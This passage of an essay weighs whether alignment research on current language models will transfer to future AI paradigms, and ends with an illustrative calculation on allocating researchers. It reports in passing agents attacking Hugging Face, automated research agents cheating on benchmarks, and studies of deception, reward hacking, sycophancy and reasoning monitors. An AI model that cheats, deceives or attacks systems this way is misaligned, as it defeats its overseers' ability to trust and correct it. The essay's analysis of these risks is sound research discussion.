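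He thinks the properties that make language models safe also limit what they can do, so developers trying to remove those limits may remove the safety too. He imagines a researcher who correctly establishes that current models don't scheme, remembers only that AI is safe, and later makes a small change to the architecture. The change invalidates the finding, but the researcher doesn't notice because the new system still looks like a language model with a minor improvement.

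One commenter called the "nearly no data" claim overstated. Observing that ordinary chatbots behave well may provide little evidence, but researchers can deliberately train a model to have a dangerous trait and run careful experiments on it. The commenter also gave a roughly 15 per cent chance that AI systems could automate research while still having to write down any serious planning in ordinary language. In that case, people could read the plans, and research on monitoring current models would be very relevant. Ruthenis conceded that his title might have been inaccurate, but stood by his main point that the limits of current models' thinking may not apply to AGI.

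Ruthenis also predicted that developers could scale language models up a thousandfold without the models developing agency, as long as the training setup stayed the same. Developers then changed the setup by adding much more reinforcement learning, and OpenAI's agents later attacked Hugging Face. The attack makes it harder to argue that systems descended from language models are too harmless to be informative. The episode also resembles his story of the small change, since reassuring findings about the chatbots of 2023 would have been a poor guide to those agents.

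### Does a new paradigm cancel earlier work?

*Does your paradigm beget new, good, paradigms?* describes a conversation in which the alignment researcher John Wentworth said that his field had no good paradigm yet and guessed that it was about three paradigms away from the right one. It also mentions that he argued online, probably with Greenblatt, about whether Greenblatt's approach was good.

People who share Wentworth's pessimism think a paradigm shift before superintelligence is practically certain, and expect progress on the present paradigm's small problems to be of little use in the next one. Defenders of current work answer that most productive research is on small problems, even in fields that needed a breakthrough first. Alignment researchers might also have a good enough paradigm already without knowing it, just as many AI researchers failed to see that deep learning had solved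 their field's central problem.

Developers could also keep using deep learning after a more competitive method appeared, so that existing safety tools still worked. But they would have to give up the advantages of the new method and trust their rivals to do the same, which is unlikely without an enforceable agreement.

Much of the dispute is about whether the shift to new learning algorithms will come before or after AI systems take over most research. If it comes after, human researchers might only need to make sure that those systems have good judgement and can be trusted with the rest. Pessimists reply that making sure of this is already most of the problem. An AI assistant could produce alignment research that looked convincing but failed on a new kind of system, and people who didn't understand which findings would carry over couldn't detect the flaw.

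The disagreement also affects which projects to fund. *What do paradigm shifts look like?* asks whether major shifts require many incremental improvements first. If they do, alignment researchers should pick good metrics and make steady progress on them, but if they don't, funders might do better to support long shots. Image recognition offers some support for both approaches. Neural networks were a long shot for decades, but a contest with a clear metric showed that they worked.

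Byrnes's work on the brain is a long shot. In *Foom & Doom 1*, he says he could be wrong and doesn't want to discourage people from planning for the possibility that language models reach superintelligence. But he regards AI before the paradigm shift he expects as a lesser problem that plenty of people are already working on.

### Leaving the research to AI systems

If nobody can prepare for an unknown algorithm, researchers might do better to develop AI systems that can do the safety research once the algorithm is known. Shah and colleagues say their approach may shift more of this work to AI if automated research speeds up progress so much that people have little time to react.

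Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes an early test of this idea. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 worked on a problem meant to resemble people supervising an AI smarter than themselves. A weak model acts as teacher to a stronger one, and the score is the proportion of the performance gap that the stronger model recovers:

score = (result − weak model's performance) / (strong model's best performance − weak model's performance).

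Two human researchers spent seven days on the problem and reached 0.23. After another five days, the copies of Claude reached 0.97, for about $18,000. Their best method also scored 0.94 on math and 0.47 on coding. But when Anthropic tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system, it gave no statistically significant improvement. Anthropic warns that such agents tend to exploit features particular to the models and data they are given. Methods that can fail to transfer between two language models may be even less likely to transfer to a different learning algorithm.

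*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) reported a broader test with Claude Opus 4.8 on ten known failures, including deception, reward hacking and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Five agents worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. The agents read earlier research, proposed a way to train a small open model, trained it for about half an hour on one chip, and used its test scores to decide what to try next. The rules prohibited them from copying the behaviour of a stronger model or using test data.

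The agents' best methods reduced all ten failures. They also improved results on tests the agents had never seen, and still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Twenty-eight safety researchers each had up to eight hours to propose methods. Their ideas covered seven of the failures, and on each of these the best automated method beat the best human one.

Anthropic reports that on deception the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap to a perfect score and the human researchers closed 20 per cent. These figures overstate the agents' advantage, because the human figure averages six people's proposals, while the agents' figure averages the best results from several automated runs. Claude's best method was only 20 per cent better than the best human proposal. The human researchers also couldn't test and revise their ideas, so Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison. The agents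 were much cheaper, at about $4 an hour compared with $150 for a human researcher.

The agents mostly refined published methods. For example, 98 per cent of their proposals on sycophancy used the same known technique. They also depended on a benchmark to optimise against, which Chen and colleagues identify as a problem for new or rare failures. A new learning algorithm could well produce failures that nobody has learned to measure. Chen and colleagues also confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Anthropic thinks they caught most of it because this model's intention to cheat still tends to show up in its written reasoning, but warns that this may not be true of future models.

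In the experiment closest to the long-term plan, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on aligning an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. In about 60 hours, Sonnet closed 65 per cent of the gap to a perfect alignment score, compared with 72 per cent for the released version of Opus 4.8, which went through Anthropic's full alignment training. This is promising for a series of similar models, but Sonnet and Opus are both language models, so the result provides little evidence about a successor that learns differently.

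Byrnes has two objections to getting this kind of help from the new systems themselves. The first is that an AI that isn't yet aligned wouldn't care about solving the alignment problem. At best it would try to impress people, who are often impressed by bad alignment ideas. The second is that the help would come too late. By the time a brain-like AI could contribute, it would be very close to superintelligence, and alignment would still require difficult conceptual work.

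He is happy for researchers to use language models, but expects the models to remain productivity tools, like programming software, and never become autonomous researchers. The August study is evidence against this, at least for problems with a measurable result, because its agents did as well when they chose their own direction as when they started from a human researcher's idea. But the study doesn't address his point about timing. To help with a brain-like successor, language models would have to do the conceptual work before the new method was powerful, without a benchmark to show whether they were right.

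### An illustrative calculation

The value of one more researcher depends on how many people already work on the same topic and on which learning algorithm a future superintelligence uses. A simple calculation with invented numbers illustrates how these two factors interact.

Suppose that research on current systems is worth 1 if current methods lead to superintelligence and 0.3 if they don't, since some of the findings would still apply. Research on possible successors is worth 0.02 if current methods continue and 0.5 if they don't. The 0.5 reflects how hard it is to study a system that doesn't exist yet. If p is the probability that current methods continue, the expected values are:

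- Current systems: p + 0.3(1 − p) = 0.3 + 0.7p
- Successors: 0.02p + 0.5(1 − p) = 0.5 − 0.48p

If each additional researcher contributes the same amount, however many others there are, the next one should choose the area with the higher expected value. That area is current systems when 0.3 + 0.7p > 0.5 − 0.48p, or when p is above about 17 per cent. Even someone who thinks a change of algorithm is fairly likely should therefore study current systems.

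Each additional researcher usually contributes less as a field grows, because others have already taken the most promising projects. Christiano reasoned similarly in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano* about work that might halve the risk from misalignment, from 10 per cent to 5. Because so few people work on it, he thought one more person could easily achieve a thousandth of that reduction, which would lower the risk by one in 20,000.

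One way to model this is to assume that the total value of the work in an area grows with the logarithm of the number of people, n. If V is the expected value calculated above, the total is V × ln n, and the next person adds about V/n. If 95 per cent of researchers study current systems, in line with Byrnes's guess about the field, and the rest study successors, the ratio is 19 to 1. Current systems then win only if

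(0.3 + 0.7p)/19 > 0.5 − 0.48p.

Multiplying both sides by 19 gives 0.3 + 0.7p > 9.5 − 9.12p, or 9.82p > 9.2. So p must now be above about 94 per cent.

The table shows the results for several values of p under logarithmic returns. In the best division of the field, each area's share of researchers is proportional to its expected value.

| Chance that current methods continue | Value of the next person on successors, relative to current systems | Best share of the field on current systems |
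|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7.6 times | 71% |
| 70% | 3.9 times | 83% |
| 80% | 2.6 times | 88% |
| 90% | 1.4 times | 93% |
| 95% | 0.9 times | 96% |

Someone who is 80 per cent confident that current methods will continue should want most researchers to study current systems. But 95 per cent of researchers already do, which is more than the best share, so that person should still advise the next researcher to study successors to current methods.

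This calculation could use the forecast in *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, which is based on Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that something will probably last about as long again as it already has. The paper gives a 25 per cent chance of an advance as big as deep learning within five years, and an even chance within about sixteen. These figures fit a simple formula in which the chance of no such advance in the next x years is 16/(16 + x).

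If such an advance would replace current methods, this chance can serve as an estimate of p. It falls below 94 per cent after about one year and below 17 per cent after about 78 years. If superintelligence arrives between those times, the next researcher should study current systems if returns are equal and successors if returns are logarithmic. In this example, crowding matters more than the forecast. An advance as big as deep learning might instead build on current methods, which would make p higher.

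The 94 per cent threshold is sensitive to the other assumptions. If returns diminish more slowly, and total value grows with the square root of the number of people, the threshold falls to 67 per cent. Researchers might also prepare for the wrong successor to current methods. If their chance of choosing the right one is only one in five, their work is worth 0.1 instead of 0.5 when current methods are replaced. Studying current systems is then always the better choice under equal returns, and the threshold under logarithmic returns is 72 per cent.

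The ratio of 19 to 1 is also uncertain. Byrnes was guessing what people expect and did not count their projects. His 95 per cent also includes people who work on governance, and much of their work would still be useful after a change of algorithm. If the true ratio is 5 to 1, the threshold is 71 per cent. Assuming logarithmic returns may also exaggerate what the first few people in a new area can do, since they have few colleagues and have to develop their own tools.

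Automated research could make the crowding worse. Agents like those in the August study do best where a benchmark can score their work, and nearly all such benchmarks are for current systems. If agents doubled research on current systems and left research on successors unchanged, the ratio would be 38 to 1 and the threshold nearly 99 per cent. Human researchers would then have more reason to work on problems that nobody can yet measure, whether in current systems or their successors.
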